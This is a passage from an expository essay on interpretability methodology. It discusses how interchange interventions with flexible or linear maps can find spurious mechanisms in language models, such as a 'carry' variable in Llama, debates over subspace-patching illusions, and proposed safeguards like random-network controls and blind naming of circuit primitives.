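Testing an algorithm by swapping activations between inputs requires a map from those activations to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if the map can take any form. Their theorem has five premises:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
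- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can be fitted to the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, for any algorithm that solves the task, some map gives it a perfect score. Roughly speaking, each activation identifies its input, so a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. It pairs every swap with an activation that makes the network give the same answer as the algorithm.

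Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such maps in practice, using the indirect-object task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With a small invertible neural network as the map, they reached 100% interchange accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, accuracy roughly followed the model's progress in training and came close to 100% only at the end.

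In a smaller network that compares vectors, an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, even flexible ones. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small, since the information seems to be present in the network.

The usual reply is to restrict the map to linear functions. This is reasonable only if networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear storage is stronger. If they are right, a linear map will miss some real mechanisms, but for a library that is probably better than accepting every mechanism someone proposes.

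Testing the map on new material also helps, because the theorem shows only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples and use it on others. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the map on one set of names and tested it on different names, interchange accuracy was low. The test set therefore needs new words as well as new sentences.

### Linear maps can mislead too

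Even a linear map can create a mechanism instead of finding one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how with a network of three units that copies a number $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3.$$

Only $h_3$ carries the number to the output. $h_1$ holds the number too, but has no effect on the output. $h_2$ could affect the output, but it is always 0.

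Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in the activation for 5 along a direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as it would if this direction stored the number. But the patch produces this output by using the difference in $h_1$ between the two inputs to switch on $h_2$, which the network never does by itself.

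Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They searched the MLP block in layer 8 for a direction that records the order of the two names. Patching along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the whole block slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the block's output cut the reduction to 13.5%. Patching along a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and still reduced it by 127.5% after a similar removal.

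In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later steps ignore, so a genuine representation will usually include some of that variation. They also argue that the check rejects $h_3$, the one unit that carries the input through to the output. When they remove the part of the $h_3$ direction that has no effect, the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5.

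Wu and colleagues got that figure because they didn't rescale the shortened direction to length 1. Patching along a direction requires this rescaling. They expected it to strengthen their case, but it gives an output of exactly 5. The misleading direction then passes the check too, because the output of this tiny network depends on only one direction. So the example can't settle the dispute. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that describing the network with different axes would swap the real and misleading directions.

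Wu and colleagues have a stronger point about GPT-2. Patching along the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and they consider this a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components contribute to the prediction, so shifting almost half of the preference is still significant. For a library of primitives, the result of replacing everything the MLP block computes seems more important. If that doesn't move the answer towards the other name, a program for the circuit shouldn't include a step there, unless two mechanisms inside the block cancel out, which Makelov and colleagues think is unlikely.

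#### A carry that the model doesn't need

A more recent study, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), removes the dependence on directions that have no effect. It begins with a deliberately absurd rule, in which sentences about a man take "is" and sentences about a woman take "are". No competent model follows this rule, but Pythia-1B has one direction that separates men from women and another that makes plural verbs more likely. A linear map could connect the two, so that swapping the subject's gender changed the verb.

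The same can happen with a rule people would expect. Children learn to add 27 and 64 by carrying a 1 from the units to the tens, and the MIB benchmark proposes that language models might do this too. If researchers replace the carry with its value from 18 + 11, which is 0, a model that carries should answer 81 instead of 91. In Llama 3.1 8B, such swaps didn't work reliably when the map could only rotate the activations. They worked much better once Sutter and colleagues let the map also stretch and mix two of the rotated dimensions.

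Further tests by Sutter and colleagues count against a real carry. Ablating the two dimensions reduced addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although other components may have compensated. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was also at right angles to the direction that changed the answer, whereas the two directions lined up in a genuine case, singular and plural agreement between subjects and verbs. The researchers could also use the same information about carrying to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would never do.

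Llama 3 models also have less need to carry than people do, because their tokenizer encodes a number such as 64 as one token rather than two digits. A researcher who started from the school method and looked only at the swaps could easily have put `carry` in the library.

Swaps are still worth doing because a failed prediction with a well-fitted map is evidence against the algorithm. If the prediction succeeds, researchers also need to show that the model uses the same directions on ordinary inputs.

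### Names that promise too much

A primitive can pass every causal test and still have a misleading name. In Balogh's template events, the operator ATRANS makes one person lose something and another gain it. In the ATOMIC results, Balogh gives the same name to an operator that only adds a possession. Yet elsewhere Balogh says that passing on information isn't ATRANS, because the person who passes it on doesn't lose it. The language model that named LILO's functions also gave some of them misleading names.

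Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than careless labels. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. Their main example is a neuron that OpenAI researchers called the "sentiment neuron" in 2017 because its activity correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. Readers naturally assume that it responds to everything they would call sentiment and to nothing else. Hewitt and colleagues would call the concept $\text{sentiment}_M$, with M for machine, to remind people that its differences from the human concept still need investigating.

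Hewitt and colleagues recommend inventing words at a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of every chair around a table would hardly ever be useful, and a word like "thing" conveys almost nothing. People must also be able to learn the concept. They cite a study that extracted unfamiliar ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues also trained new words that a language model could read in a prompt, including one that controls the length of its answers, without changing the model's weights.

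Hewitt and colleagues argue that we need new words even if existing ones can describe anything at enough length, because long descriptions are hard to combine. English speakers can form "houseboat" because they don't have to define a house every time. Hewitt and colleagues also disagree with the objection that machine concepts will come to resemble human ones as models improve. They expect the two to diverge once machines can do things that people can't.

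The argument for new words is stronger for `add` or `sentiment` than for `previous`, because `previous` has a definition that researchers can test directly. A new word also doesn't explain anything by itself. Stitch produces functions with unfamiliar names, and those names made LILO's language model worse at using the functions. A definition and examples of where the function works and fails make an unfamiliar name usable in a library.

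### Why familiar primitives are still attractive

An explanation that nobody can follow has little value, even if it is accurate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts. People can use `add` to predict an answer, but they couldn't do it by thinking through 3,200 arithmetic neurons. Familiar operations are also easier to criticise. Researchers could tell that the carry was suspicious partly because they already knew what a carry should do.

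Short programs may also generalise better, because they have less room for accidental features of the examples used to find them. Among the small transformers that Huang and colleagues decompiled, the ones that handled longer inputs than those in training were also much more likely to reduce to a short program. But each of those networks learned a single formal task, so the result doesn't show that the shorter of two descriptions of a language model will predict its behaviour better on new text.

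A familiar operation also isn't always short to describe, because `add` takes one symbol only if somebody has put it in the base language. Familiar primitives still seem reasonable as first guesses and readable summaries, but they need more safeguards against error than unfamiliar ones because readers are less likely to question them.

### Safeguards

One precaution is to leave an operation unexplained if it doesn't meet the definition of any primitive. The program would then keep the original matrix or group of neurons under a neutral label such as `rest_1`. Huang and colleagues already leave most of their learned matrices in place when no entry on their hand-written list fits. Researchers should report how many bits these remainders take and how much accuracy the model loses without them. The 9% of arithmetic neurons that fit no heuristic would be one such remainder. If several libraries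 score about equally well, researchers should publish all of them, or at least the functions on which they differ.

Researchers should also run the whole procedure on material that contains nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing so many locations. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. A simple classifier could still use the model's activations to get some information about whether film reviews were positive.

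A random network is the easiest control for primitives. If the matching rule finds `previous` or `carry` about as often in a random network as in the trained one, the rule is too permissive. This test is easy to pass, so it would be better to add networks in which only one block has random weights, and networks trained on a different task.

Shuffling the catalogue tests the library learner rather than the matching rule. Researchers could randomly exchange pieces of the same type between programs, for instance by swapping the `select` conditions of two circuits. Every program would still be valid and about as long as before, but any real pattern in how the operations fit together would disappear, so the learner should save much less. Twenty shuffles are enough for a basic test. If the real catalogue gives a larger saving than all twenty shuffled versions, the probability of this happening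 by chance is at most 1 in 21, just under 5%.

A test on unseen circuits is better if it holds back whole behaviours. If induction circuits from two sizes of Pythia end up on opposite sides of the split, the library will do well by matching a near-copy. The researchers should fix the base language, the matching rule and the library before anyone looks at the held-back circuits. They should then report the saving compared with the base language alone, because a general enough base language can describe every circuit without a library. This comparison exposed the tenth of a bit in Balogh's results.

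Hiding the names would reduce the influence of expectations. The library learner could give each function a random code, and one group of researchers could record what they expect to happen when the function is ablated or its inputs are exchanged. Another group could run those tests knowing only the code and the predictions. The researchers would name the function only after these tests. To test the name, they would show it to some readers and the definition to others, and ask both groups to predict the function's output on new inputs. If the readers who saw only the name did much worse, the name would need changing, even if it sounded natural.

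A learned library should be compared with a hand-written one of the same size. Balogh's comparison used 14 learned operators, including the four generic ones, but only seven of Schank's. For circuits, several experts could each write down ten functions before seeing what the learner found. All the libraries would use the same base language, and their definitions would count toward description length in the same way. If an expert's list shortened the descriptions of unseen circuits just as much without losing faithfulness, it would be the better library, because people could use it immediately. If the learned functions did clearly better, the ones responsible for the improvement would be the best candidates for new words.
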